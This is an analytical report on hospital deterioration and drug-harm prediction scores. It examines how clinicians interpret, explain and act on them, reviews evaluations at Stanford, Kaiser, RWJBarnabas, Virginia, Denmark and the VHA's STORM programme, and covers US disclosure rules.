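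Someone who builds or buys a model can also check whether it adds much to a few obvious facts. Sivaraman and colleagues developed software that trains a second model on only the five most important inputs and warns the user if this smaller model reaches 95% of the full model's performance. If nurses on the ward already know those five inputs, the full model may not be worth interrupting them for.

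A doctor can't tell from a score of 60 how the developers defined the outcome, including whether they counted rapid response calls as deteriorations and whether the prediction covers 12 hours or 24. She needs documentation for that, preferably before her shift.

The most important check is to measure the score's accuracy locally, which the hospital has to do with its own records because no individual can do it from experience. Suppose a doctor remembers 40 flagged patients from the past year, of whom 6 deteriorated. She would estimate the positive predictive value at 15%, but with so few patients the true figure could plausibly be from 7% to 29%. She would also struggle to count the patients the score missed, since many of them were on other wards or other people's shifts.

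*Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* (2022) reports interviews with 46 clinicians, administrators, developers and other staff at an academic medical centre. They wanted to know who had built a model and who used it, how it worked, whether anyone had reviewed and updated it, and which patients it had been tested on. They didn't expect to have time to assess the statistics themselves, so they looked for approval from institutions they trusted. Such approval is a weak substitute for local testing. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, was already in wide use when it performed poorly at Michigan.

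### Why contributing factors are not causes

Some displays list the inputs that raised a patient's score the most. In a logistic regression, the contribution of an input is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and a reference value:

contribution of input j = bⱼ × (xⱼ − reference value of xⱼ)

Contributions add up in log odds, so each one multiplies the odds. Here is an invented list for the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia. With typical values for these four inputs, her risk would be 4%, and her actual values together raise it to 12%. The last two columns give a way to remove each factor and the risk the model would then show.

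| Factor | Multiplies the odds by | How to remove it | Risk shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 breaths per minute | 1.5 | Give an opioid | 8% |
| Lactate test ordered | 1.4 | Don't order the test | 9% |
| Heart rate 114 | 1.3 | Give a drug that slows the heart | 10% |
| Temperature 38.6 °C | 1.2 | Give paracetamol | 10% |

Each of these lowers the score without treating the pneumonia. The opioid and the heart drug could be dangerous, because her fast breathing and fast pulse may be keeping her body supplied with oxygen. The list shows how the formula got from 4% to 12%, but not what would happen to the patient if someone changed one of the inputs. Asthma, similarly, lowered the predicted risk of death from pneumonia without protecting anyone.

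For models made of decision trees, developers often use SHAP values to explain predictions. A SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when one input is added to various combinations of the others. Inputs that tend to change together, such as breathing rate and oxygen saturation, share the measured contribution, so a medically important sign can rank low because a related one is also included.

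A nurse in the study by Butler and colleagues wanted to see the values behind a score because they would show "what is deteriorating the patient". Her example was a critically low potassium, which the team should correct because it puts the heart at risk. She was right about potassium, but doctors know about that risk from other evidence, and it would justify treatment even if potassium came last on the list of factors behind the score. A physician in the same study looked at a longer list and asked, "What am I going to do about the chloride at the bottom?" Another thought the display should make clear that the factors only explain why the score was 3. Otherwise, he would assume they were what he should worry about.

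Used that way, the list of factors still helps doctors check the score. If the top factor is a heart rate of 190 and the patient's pulse is 80, the recorded heart rate is wrong, and so is the score. If the top factor is the patient's age, which can't be treated, the doctor may want to know what the score would be without it.

### Silencing doubtful predictions

If clinicians can't reliably spot bad predictions, developers could try to filter them out before clinicians see them. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*, propose a second model, an auditor, to suppress the first model's poor predictions.

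On the invented ward, the score flags 125 patients, of whom 30 deteriorate. Suppose an auditor silences 40 of those flags, 36 of them false and 4 true. The positive predictive value rises from 24% to 31%, but the number of patients who deteriorate without a flag rises from 20 to 24. A hospital could make a similar trade-off by raising the threshold, so an auditor is useful only if it identifies false flags better than the score does. It might do so when the false flags come from missing or unusual data rather than from a risk near the threshold.

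A withheld score also has to look different from a low one. If the software leaves the space blank, a nurse may assume the score is low, and the auditor will have replaced an error of commission with one of omission. A message such as "no reliable score, assess the patient" avoids this. It would suit Epic's second sepsis model in a patient's first hour, before the blood count is back.

### US rules on review and disclosure

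American law relies heavily on clinicians' ability to check software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software's advice.

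The FDA's 2022 guidance read this exemption narrowly. It cited automation bias as a concern and treated software for time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as a device. The agency also wants developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review the reasoning. Malcom and Smith contrast this policy with Jabbour's experiment, in which clinicians could see the clue on X-ray heatmaps and still made mistakes. The experiment doesn't settle how well clinicians would review a deterioration score explained by a list of vital signs, which they read every day. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed part of the guidance. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions, including independent review.

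Separate disclosure rules came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for health records. They required developers to give users information about predictive tools in certified software, including, according to Healthcare Dive, how to use the tool, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains it. These rules, which became known as "model card" requirements, took effect at the end of 2024. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains that they applied to predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified products.

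In December 2025, only about a year later, ONC proposed to withdraw them. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Clinicians in both sets of interviews wanted this information. That isn't evidence that it improves care, but a year was very little time to gather such evidence. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were.

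The final rule came out on October 28, 2026, and takes effect on December 28. ONC removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it adopted its proposal on predictive tools in full. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes all the disclosure requirements for these tools and the requirement that developers manage the tools' risks. Developers may still have duties under customer contracts, applicable FDA rules and nondiscrimination laws, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

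### Reviewing a proprietary score at five in the morning

The night doctor who gets an alert about the woman with pneumonia can't usefully review the basis of an Epic index score, because the screen doesn't show how the formula weighs its inputs. Publishing the formula wouldn't help him much, and nobody can work through the decision trees of a model like eCARTv5 by hand while a patient is getting worse. Sivaraman and colleagues add that explanations at the moment of decision often give users more to think about and make the tool less valuable to them.

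He can assess the patient himself by checking that the readings are real, adding up NEWS2, which takes a minute, and examining her. If he reaches the same conclusion as the score, he has a good reason to act, but their agreement is only weak evidence that the score is sound, because both relied on the same pulse and breathing rate. If he disagrees, he usually can't find out whether the model was wrong or detected a pattern he missed.

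A clinician can reasonably visit a patient because of a score he doesn't understand, since a bedside visit is worth making even at a 5% risk. Moving the patient to intensive care requires stronger evidence, but by then he has his own findings to rely on. It is dangerous for a hospital to attach a costly treatment directly to the alert, because then nobody has to examine the patient first.

People with access to the hospital's data and the vendor's documentation need to review the formula itself during the day. A large hospital system can require the old disclosures in its next contract. A small hospital has less bargaining power and often fewer analysts, and independent hospitals were already much less likely than those in larger systems to have checked their models for accuracy.

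## Using a deterioration score to start a conversation

A night doctor who examines the woman with pneumonia at five in the morning without talking to anyone may not find out that she has been confused since midnight. The nurse knows this from the woman's daughter, but may not have heard that the lactate came back normal. A red marker shows neither fact, so the obvious remedy is for the doctor and nurse to talk.

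Some hospital programmes, including one at Stanford Hospital, are based on the idea that a deterioration score should start a clinical conversation, not end one. In *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (Armitage, 2024), Ron Li, the doctor who led the Stanford programme, says the alert triggers "basically a conversation that otherwise may not have happened".

### The argument, premise by premise

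1. The score leaves out facts that bear on this patient's risk.
2. It does not identify what is wrong with her.
3. It does not contain what she wants.
4. People on the ward know these things or can find them out, and talking brings them together while there is still time to act.
5. So staff should respond to a flag by talking, and decide what to do afterwards.

A score leaves out some information. The inputs to the Epic index don't include a daughter's remark at the bedside, for example, or what the woman said about intensive care after her last stay. Her score of 67 also doesn't identify the cause, which could be a spreading pneumonia, a clot in the lung, a bleed or too much fluid. A drip that helps with a bleed would harm her if she already has too much fluid.

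Whether talking can supply all this in time depends on how the ward works, and sometimes it can't. Perhaps nobody knows what is wrong, no treatment would help, or the nurse and the doctor have already talked. In the woman's case the nurse phoned at 2:20, so the alert at five prompts a second conversation, which is worth having mainly because of what the daughter has said since. The patient's wishes are especially difficult because two members of staff can't learn them from each other unless one of them has asked her.

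The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that ten minutes of discussion does more good than ten minutes used another way, such as having an intensive care nurse come straight to the bedside. Hospitals have judged this differently.

### What counts as starting or ending one

A hospital uses a deterioration score to start a conversation if a flag leads at least two people who know different things about the patient to discuss her care, and if they begin with every option open, including not intervening.

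Even staff who don't treat every patient with a red marker can let a score end a conversation in less obvious ways. Suppose the nurse who is worried about the 45-year-old after bowel surgery does phone the doctor. The doctor looks up the score, sees 22 and says, "Call me if he goes red." The nurse's observation about the patient's belly then has no effect on his care. Because no alert fired, a hospital that reviews only its alerts will never find this call. Staff can also skip a discussion and tick the box confirming that it took place, as some clinicians may have done in the Vanderbilt suicide-risk trial.

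Making a score available doesn't by itself start conversations. A randomized trial at one transplant centre included 76 kidney recipients whose transplants were working poorly. For 36 of them, the record showed a model's estimate of the risk of losing the kidney within a year. Over the next 12 months, 14 of these patients reported a conversation about what to do if the kidney failed, compared with 16 of the other 40. The trial was small, but it showed no sign of a benefit, and users described low uptake and obstacles in their workflow.

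### The Stanford programme

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes software at Stanford that alerts a patient's nurse and physician when the Epic index reaches 65. The alert directs them to hold a short structured discussion, known as a huddle, in which they work through a checklist of possible reasons for the decline and consider what might prevent it. The programme encourages them to make contingency plans but does not require any particular treatment.

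Holdsworth and colleagues described an earlier plan for this programme that would have alerted physicians first. In the version Gallo and colleagues evaluated, physicians and nurses both got the alert. Li told Armitage that his team wanted nurses to feel able to start a discussion about changing a patient's care. He also said the alert originally went out when patients were already deteriorating, which the team did not find very helpful.

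For the woman with pneumonia, the discussion might go like this.

| | The nurse | The doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns | Confused since midnight, according to her daughter | Breathing faster, but the lactate was normal |
| Likely causes | Has been coughing after sips of water | Pneumonia not responding, or fluid going into her lungs |
| Response | Nothing by mouth for now, and checks every hour | New chest X-ray, review of the antibiotic, a talk with her about intensive care |

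They might also agree that if the woman's oxygen saturation drops below 90%, the nurse will call the rapid response team without phoning the doctor first. Neither could have filled in this table alone. The most useful entry may be the cough, which the nurse had noticed but had no reason to report until someone asked about causes.

Before the launch, the hospital tested the index on 6,232 of its own patients. About 20% of the patients it flagged deteriorated within 6 to 18 hours, which Li called "accurate enough to warrant a conversation". By the threshold formula, he is right if the benefit of one useful discussion is at least as great as the harm of four unnecessary ones. That seems a safe assumption for a discussion of a few minutes, but it would be a poor one for treatment with a risky drug.

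Gallo and colleagues report that the threshold of 65 gave a positive predictive value (precision) of 20% and a sensitivity (recall) of 20%, though the sensitivity gets less attention. When the two are equal, there are as many flags as deteriorations. So for every 100 patients who deteriorate, staff would get 100 prompts to talk, 20 of them about a patient who does deteriorate. The other 80 deteriorations would come without a prompt in the intended window, so a ward that waited for the alert before talking would miss most of the patients who needed the conversation.

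The high threshold kept the number of discussions manageable. Over 22 months, 771 patients reached a score of 65 or more, a little over one patient a day across the participating units. Some of them were receiving only comfort care, and the programme did not send alerts about those patients.

### Comparing patients on either side of 65

Gallo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which takes advantage of an arbitrary cut-off, instead of randomization. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is probably much like one whose score peaks at 66, and a single heart rate reading could account for the difference. But only the second patient's nurse and doctor get an alert.

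The researchers plotted the share of patients who had a bad event against the highest score each patient reached. They fitted one line to the patients below 65 and another to those at or above it. Sicker patients have more events, so both lines might slope upwards, but without an alert they should meet at 65. The estimated effect is the gap between them:

effect = event rate approaching 65 from above − event rate approaching 65 from below

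For example, if the line for scores below the threshold ends at 30% and the line for scores above it starts at 20%, the alert and everything that followed it prevented events in about 10 of every 100 patients at the threshold.

The study covered 9,938 patients admitted to four general medical units between January 2021 and November 2022. The main analysis used the 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of 65, and gave more weight to those closest to 65. The researchers counted rapid response calls, moves to intensive care and cardiac arrests as escalations.

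| Outcome | Change at the threshold, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Any escalation | −10.4 (−20.1 to −0.8) |
| Any escalation or death in hospital | −7.0 (−16.6 to 2.6) |
| Move to intensive care | −7.5 (−16.7 to 1.6) |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 (−11.3 to 3.1) |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 (−6.4 to 5.6) |

The estimate implies that one escalation was avoided for about every 10 patients at the threshold, but the interval is wide enough to include one for every 5 or one for every 125.

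A weak point of the method is the choice of how many patients around the threshold to include. A standard procedure gave 6.09 points on either side, but the researchers thought an outlier had influenced it and chose 7, which gave a slightly smaller effect. They found an improvement at every width they tried, but beyond 9 points the interval included zero.

The other checks are reassuring. Patients' age and other illnesses did not change abruptly at a score of 65, and patients did not cluster on one side of it. The best check used 1,731 patients whose scores the software had calculated silently before the programme reached their units. Among them, the estimate was a rise of 2.7 points (interval −3.7 to 9.1), so the ten-point fall is unlikely to be caused by how the index behaves around 65.

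### Why the result doesn't isolate the conversation

Gallo and colleagues state that they tested the model, alert and shared workflow as a package and did not try to find out which part worked. Patients who scored below 65 received none of it. A plain request to look at the patient might have done as much as the huddle, or the checklist might have helped a doctor who filled it in alone. Separating these effects would require different comparisons.

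| Group A | Group B | A difference would show the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and discussion | Neither | The whole package (Stanford's comparison) |
| Alert and discussion | Alert alone | The discussion |
| Alert and discussion | Discussion of patients whom nurses choose | Choosing patients by score |

None of the studies discussed here made the second or third comparison. The third matters because hospitals might not need a score to start the conversation. A midnight round in which each nurse names the patient who worries her most might work as well as the alert.

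The outcome is also hard to interpret because most escalations are staff decisions. A discussion could have reduced escalations because earlier treatment stopped patients from getting worse, or because a nurse and a doctor who had just agreed on a plan felt less need for outside help. Data on deaths would help distinguish these explanations, but the study was too small. Its estimate is compatible with anything from six fewer deaths per 100 patients to nearly six more.

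The result also applies only to patients close to 65. Gallo and colleagues suggest that people with much higher scores may be so obviously ill that an alert is redundant, while those with much lower scores have little risk to reduce. Nor does it show how well staff learned what patients wanted. The programme excluded patients on comfort care from its alerts, so it relied on somebody having already had that conversation. (The researchers could not identify these patients in the data, so they left them in the analysis, which probably makes the measured effect smaller.)

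### A nurse between the software and the ward

In Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor programme, remote nurses review the records of patients the model flags as high-risk before anyone on the ward hears about the flag. The nurses then pass their findings to the hospital's rapid response team. Mortality within 30 days of an alert was lower in the programme at this large American health system than in a comparison group (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% interval 0.78 to 0.90).

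The Kaiser evaluation, one of the largest in the field, did not assign patients to the programme at random, and Gallo and colleagues count it among the studies whose comparisons are open to bias. Like the Stanford study, it tested a package of measures, but the packages differed. The remote nurse can spot an impossible pulse or an outdated blood pressure reading and spare the ward a false alarm. She can't see the patient, though, and she learns what the patient's daughter said only if someone at the hospital speaks to the bedside nurse.

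A deterioration model at Duke's hospitals in North Carolina pages staff without such a filter. According to DIHI, the health innovation institute that developed it, the model updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and sends a page when the risk is above a threshold. It then holds back further pages about that patient for six hours to limit alarm fatigue and let new data accumulate.

Because of that pause, it matters whether the first conversation ends with agreement on what would make the staff look again. Suppose a page comes at 5 a.m., the staff decide that the patient is stable, and she gets worse at 7. The next page can't come until 11. Without that agreement, her nurse has to reopen the question alone, against a recent decision that she was stable.

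### Calling the rapid response team automatically

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends alerts from the Epic index to its rapid response team instead of the ward team. It divides the index into green (0 to 30), yellow (31 to 59) and red (60 or more). A red score triggers a text message to the rapid response team's phones with the main reason for the score. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the committee in charge wanted to avoid delays and spare bedside nurses and attending doctors the administrative work.

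The group piloted the system at its main hospital in May 2023 and extended it to the others by March 2024. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced results from 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, published in NEJM AI. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the system to 18.6% after it. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

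After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82). The unadjusted percentages give an odds ratio of 0.76, so differences between the earlier and later patients account for part of the raw fall. With a starting death rate of 23.1%, an odds ratio of 0.82 means a rate of about 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients, which is still a large effect.

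The extra calls alone could hardly have produced the whole fall in deaths. For every 100 stays, about 12 more included a call and there were about 3 fewer deaths after adjustment, so roughly one in four additional calls would have had to save a life. Calls may also have come earlier for patients who would have had one anyway, or something else may have been lowering deaths at the same time.

### What a before-and-after comparison can't exclude

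Adjusting for patients' risk doesn't account for other changes between the two periods. The New Jersey group was finishing its move to Epic's record system while it introduced the alerts, and it trained staff to use the index. Andy Anderson, its chief medical officer, told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that introducing the warnings had shown the need to organize the rapid response teams, and better-organized teams might have saved lives even without a score.

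The death rate among high-risk patients can also fall because the group itself changes. Suppose that before the training, 1,000 patients reached the red category and 231 of them died. After the training, nurses measure vital signs more often and catch more brief spikes, so 1,242 patients reach it. If the same 231 people die, the death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.6%, but nobody has benefited. Risk adjustment would remove much of this effect if it accounted for how mild the extra cases were. Nothing in the published figures suggests that this happened, but the death rate alone can't rule it out.

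Hospital mortality also depends on where patients die. If a rapid response team talks to a very sick man about his wishes and he goes home with hospice care, his death will not be counted as a hospital death. That may be an excellent result for him, but he has not lived longer because of it. Kaiser's measure, death within 30 days of an alert, is less affected by where patients die.

Patients whose scores peaked just below 60 could help show whether the calls reduced deaths. They got no automatic call, but any general improvement in the hospitals should have helped them too. If their death rate fell as much as the rate among patients who triggered calls, that would suggest a cause other than the calls. If it didn't fall, the calls would be a more likely explanation, and if it rose, the calls could have been drawing staff away from them. RWJBarnabas Health gives no figure for this group in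 its announcement.

Six months after the full launch, and well before the study came out, the group's leaders told Becker's Hospital Review that inpatient mortality was down 15% and that the tool had saved about 100 lives. These figures had not been peer reviewed. Such confidence makes it hard to withhold a system from some hospitals for comparison. A staggered launch can avoid this problem because every hospital eventually gets the system, in random order. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a trial of this type, known as a stepped-wedge trial, in several South Korean hospitals. The team includes researchers at VUNO, a company in Seoul.

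### Does automatic escalation beat discussion?

The New Jersey and Stanford studies are too different to test the argument for conversation by comparing their results. Stanford asked staff to talk and found no clear effect on deaths, while RWJBarnabas called in experts without that conversation and reported far fewer deaths. But Stanford's study was much smaller and could not have detected a fall of three deaths per 100. It also measured the effect at a score of 65, while RWJBarnabas measured the effect across all its high-risk patients.

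They also disagree about what a good result looks like. A rapid response call was a bad outcome at Stanford, which hoped to prevent it. In New Jersey the call was the treatment on offer, and the rise in calls was a sign that the system was working. If Stanford had used the New Jersey system, its main outcome would have got worse by design. (The CONCERN trial, where unexpected moves to intensive care rose and deaths fell, shows why it is risky to count escalations as failures.)

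The strongest argument for automatic calls is that clinicians don't always act on optional prompts. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, alerts on general wards suggested a review but did not require one. Clinicians reassessed or treated 1,409 of the 2,906 flagged patients (48%) within 24 hours. Some of the others may have needed nothing, but clinicians are unlikely to have considered every one of them and decided that.

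In the same study, cardiac arrests were about half as common among patients who had a review (1.06% compared with 2.07%). This is weak evidence that reviews work, because patients were grouped by what clinicians did after the alert. A patient who arrested an hour after the alert, before anyone could get to him, was counted as not reviewed. The percentages imply about 15 arrests in the reviewed group and 31 in the other. If eight of those 31 patients arrested before a review they would otherwise have had, counting them in the reviewed group would remove the difference.

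Randomized evidence supports automatic calls less than the New Jersey figures do. Gallo and colleagues cite a 2021 review that found only one trial of a deterioration score that had randomized individual patients. Alerts in that trial went to a rapid response team, as in New Jersey, and there was no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. The trial tested an older score when hospitals had less experience with such systems, and transfers to intensive care didn't rise significantly in New Jersey either. Still, it is the closest thing to a fair test of automatic calls. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports a more favourable result from a non-randomized study in New York, where patients were 43% more likely to have their care escalated when alerts went out and significantly less likely to die.

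RWJBarnabas did not automate treatment decisions. A red score brings a team to the bedside, who then decide whether the patient needs anything. Under the group's guidelines, the tool supplements doctors' own assessment and does not replace it. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than to the algorithm itself.

The two programmes differ less in treatment than in how they direct clinicians' attention. At Stanford, the nurse and the doctor who already know the patient decide whether to call anyone else. In New Jersey, software triggers that call, so a busy ward or an irritable doctor at five in the morning can't delay it. The drawback is that the people who arrive have probably never met the patient. They have to ask the nurse what has changed and the family what the patient would want, which is the conversation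 the Stanford programme was meant to prompt, with an intensive care specialist added.

If the New Jersey study's result holds up, it is evidence against one version of the slogan, because it suggests that letting the ward team choose whether to respond may lead to more deaths. It isn't evidence against the view that a score should leave the choice of treatment open. A hospital would contradict that view if it sent every patient with a score of 60 to intensive care, but RWJBarnabas did not do this.

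A hospital with a well-staffed rapid response team could sensibly use both systems, holding a discussion at a moderate score and calling the team automatically at a high one. A small hospital whose team is one nurse with her own patients may have to rely on the ward staff.

### Trials of displayed and adjusted scores

In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) studied a visual display of estimated risk at the University of Virginia. The display draws on patients' continuous heart monitoring. Random assignment guards against the trends over time that can distort a before-and-after study. But a trial of a display compares showing staff the risk with not showing it, so it can't establish whether a structured discussion would do more good than an automatic call.

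Danish hospitals use an early warning score based on NEWS, which leaves little room for individual assessment. In *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score*, Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues (2022) tested a version that let nurses include their own assessment in the score. The record system added up the points from the vital signs as usual, then prompted nurses to reconsider the total. They could raise it by up to 6 points or lower it by up to 4, and the adjusted total determined how often staff checked the patient and whom they called.

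At 2 a.m., when the woman with pneumonia had a total of 5, a nurse who found her confused could have raised her score to 8 and triggered an emergency response three hours before her vital signs did. For a man whose breathing is always fast because of old lung disease, the nurse could subtract the points his breathing rate added and avoid an unnecessary call. Letting nurses raise a score by more than they can lower it makes sense if missing a sick patient is worse than making an unnecessary check.

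Eight hospitals took part from October 2018 to October 2019, according to the registry entry that Syfrah (2018) reproduces. Each used both versions at different times, in random order. This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The outcome was death within 30 days. The researchers expected the gain to come from fewer unnecessary observations, so they also counted how many times a day staff scored each patient. This design suits a hospital that wants to give nurses more say without endangering patients, but even a clear success would not mean that nurses' adjustments save lives.

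Adjusting a score is quicker than having a discussion, and everyone who opens the chart sees the result, but they see the nurse's conclusion without her reasons. Three points added for new confusion look the same as three added for a vague unease. An adjustment can also mix up predictions and values. Suppose a nurse takes 4 points off the score of a dying man because he has asked for peace and quiet at night. His risk hasn't changed, but there is less reason to wake him. A doctor who sees the lower score on the list can't tell, without asking her, whether she thought the man's risk was lower or was respecting his wishes.

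## Scores for harm from medicines

When a medicine puts a patient at risk, the doctor can often remove the source of the danger by stopping it, whereas a nurse who takes four points off a patient's early warning score only changes how often staff check him. A good forecast of an adverse drug event, such as a bleed or an overdose, would therefore be unusually useful. Such forecasts are difficult to make, and testing them is even more difficult.

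### What makes drug harm hard to predict

Suppose a woman of 82 takes a new sleeping tablet and falls two nights later on her way to the toilet. Her record will show a broken wrist. If that entry doesn't mention the tablet, a model trained on the record will count her as unharmed by the drug. A pharmacist may suspect the tablet, and a colleague may reply that she fell twice last year without it. Nobody can check whether she would have fallen that night without the tablet, so whether her fall is labelled as harm from the drug depends on who reviews the case.

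*Prediction tools to prioritise hospitalised adult patients* (Gutteridge, Babu and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of adverse drug events among inpatients ranging from 2.4% to 30%. One review of more than 4,000 admissions found a rate of 19%, with about a third of the events judged preventable. Some of this variation must come from real differences between wards, but much of it probably comes from what researchers count and how thoroughly they look for it.

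A prescriber who acts on a correct forecast can make it look wrong. Suppose a score gives a man on gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, a 20% risk of kidney injury. If his doctor switches him to another antibiotic and his kidneys stay healthy, a validation study counts the flag as a false alarm. Deterioration scores have the same problem when staff respond well, but changing a prescription takes only a minute and can remove the whole hazard. The 20% risk alone is also not enough to decide whether to switch, because the other drug may treat the infection less well.

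### Interaction warnings and patient scores

Most drug warnings in the health record come from fixed rules about pairs of drugs, not from risk scores. If the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and a doctor orders the antibiotic clarithromycin, a rule produces a warning because the antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect. The same warning appears for a fit man of 40 and for a woman of 85 with failing kidneys, because the software doesn't estimate each patient's chance of bleeding.

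A patient-level score estimates the chance of medication harm from facts such as age, kidney function, past reactions and the number of medicines. But a high score doesn't identify which drug to change. A pharmacist could reasonably use the score to choose a patient, and drug-interaction rules to check that patient's drugs.

### Choosing whose medicines to review first

Hospital pharmacists can't review every patient's medicines every day. According to one British study cited by Gutteridge and colleagues, they spend an hour a day deciding whom to see and another half-hour collecting data for checking patients' medication lists. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Risk Categories for Prioritising Patients* describes choosing patients with either a prediction model or a checklist that experts have agreed on, with items such as taking many medicines, taking a high-risk drug like insulin or an opioid,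 and having abnormal kidney results.

With a model, the software might score all 120 patients overnight, and a pharmacist who has time for 25 would start with the highest scores. Her first patient has a high score because he is 84, has poor kidney function and takes 14 medicines. When she reads his chart, she finds that nobody has lowered the dose of his blood thinner since his kidneys got worse, and she phones the doctor.

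Gutteridge and colleagues found 32 such tools in 18 earlier reviews. Only six had an external validation, and the researchers knew of none in routine use. The best external AUROC was 0.75, for a Spanish tool called the DRP Risk Score, which uses 14 risk factors to predict drug-related problems. *Development and validation of a risk prediction tool for drug-related problems* quotes a standard European definition of these problems, which covers anything about drug therapy that "actually or potentially interferes with desired health outcomes". This includes errors that injure no one, such as a double dose that a pharmacist catches before the nurse gives it. A tool that predicts such problems partly predicts where a pharmacist will find work to do, which is a sensible aim.

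The review reports no positive predictive values, but its figures for two other tools allow a rough estimate of them. In external tests, BADRI, which predicts adverse drug reactions in people aged 65 or over, had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 55%. MERIS, which predicts medication errors, had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 85%. The table applies these figures to three rates of harm from the published range.

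| Share of patients with the outcome | Positive predictive value, BADRI | Positive predictive value, MERIS |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 4% | 9% |
| 19% | 30% | 47% |
| 30% | 44% | 62% |

The rates are for adverse drug events in general, so they fit neither tool exactly. A broader definition of the outcome makes it more common, which alone can make the same tool look much better. At the middle rate, BADRI would flag 524 of every 1,000 patients, which hardly narrows the list. If only a third of the events were preventable, about one flagged patient in ten would have an event that a pharmacist could prevent.

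Gutteridge and colleagues consider BADRI and the DRP Risk Score the most promising, though they note a high risk of bias in the studies behind both. They also want someone to test whether the tools improve the choice of patients. The strongest trial evidence on a medicine-related score concerns opioids and comes from outside this group.

### STORM and the team review

*Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model* recounts that the 2016 US guidelines on opioid prescribing led to blanket limits on dose and supply, and then to worry that patients in pain were going untreated. An individual risk estimate could in principle do better than a blanket limit. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, built the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) to estimate individual patients' risk.

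STORM estimates the chance that a patient with an opioid prescription will have an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year. Its inputs include mental health diagnoses, substance use disorders, high opioid doses, earlier adverse events and emergency visits. The dashboard shows clinicians the percentage, a risk category and the main risk factors. It also lists protective steps, such as providing a kit of naloxone (a drug that reverses an opioid overdose), and shows whether the patient has had them.

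In March 2018 the VHA required its medical centres to have a team review every patient in the "very high" category. The team had to include people with expertise in the common risk factors, such as addiction or mental illness, and agree on one treatment strategy. The category initially covered patients with a predicted risk of at least 16.56%, who made up the top 1%.

Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, evaluated what happened when the VHA lowered that threshold to 6.09%, or the top 5%. Their stepped-wedge trial took in all 140 medical centres. Half of them, chosen at random, switched in February 2019 and the rest in August. So the VHA randomized neither patients nor the score, which every centre already had, but the date on which a centre had to start reviewing a larger group. (A separate randomization, which *Protocol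 for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes, gave half of the centres a notice that missing a target for completed reviews would bring extra support and oversight.)

The analysis covered 44,042 patients between the top 1% and the top 5%, the group whose treatment changed, and followed each for up to 127 days.

| | Before the switch | After the switch | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
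|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 32,197 | 11,845 | |
| Had a team review | 4.2% | 29.8% | 5.1 (3.64–7.23) |
| Any serious adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% | no significant change |
| Died, any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | 0.78 (0.65–0.94) |

After adjustment, the odds of death were 22% lower under the wider mandate, although the raw death rate was slightly higher. This design needs some adjustment because patients in the "after" group come from later months, and anything else that changed over time would distort a simple comparison. But the result then depends on the statistical model being right. Strombotne and colleagues also added mortality as an exploratory outcome after the trial had started. They had a good reason, since the VHA learns of nearly every death but knows about an overdose or a fall only if its own staff record it. More reviews could also uncover more of these events and hide a real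 improvement.

The reviews alone do not easily explain an effect this large. An odds ratio of 0.78 would lower the death rate from 6.7% to about 5.3%, or 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The mandate produced about 256 extra reviews per 1,000 patients, which works out to one death avoided for every 18 extra reviews. Among 18 average patients in this group, only 1.2 would have died in the period, so the reviews would have had to prevent about four in five of those deaths. That seems unlikely, because 6% to 7% of the patients had metastatic cancer, and the records show 448 opioid overdoses, fatal or not, against 2,965 deaths.

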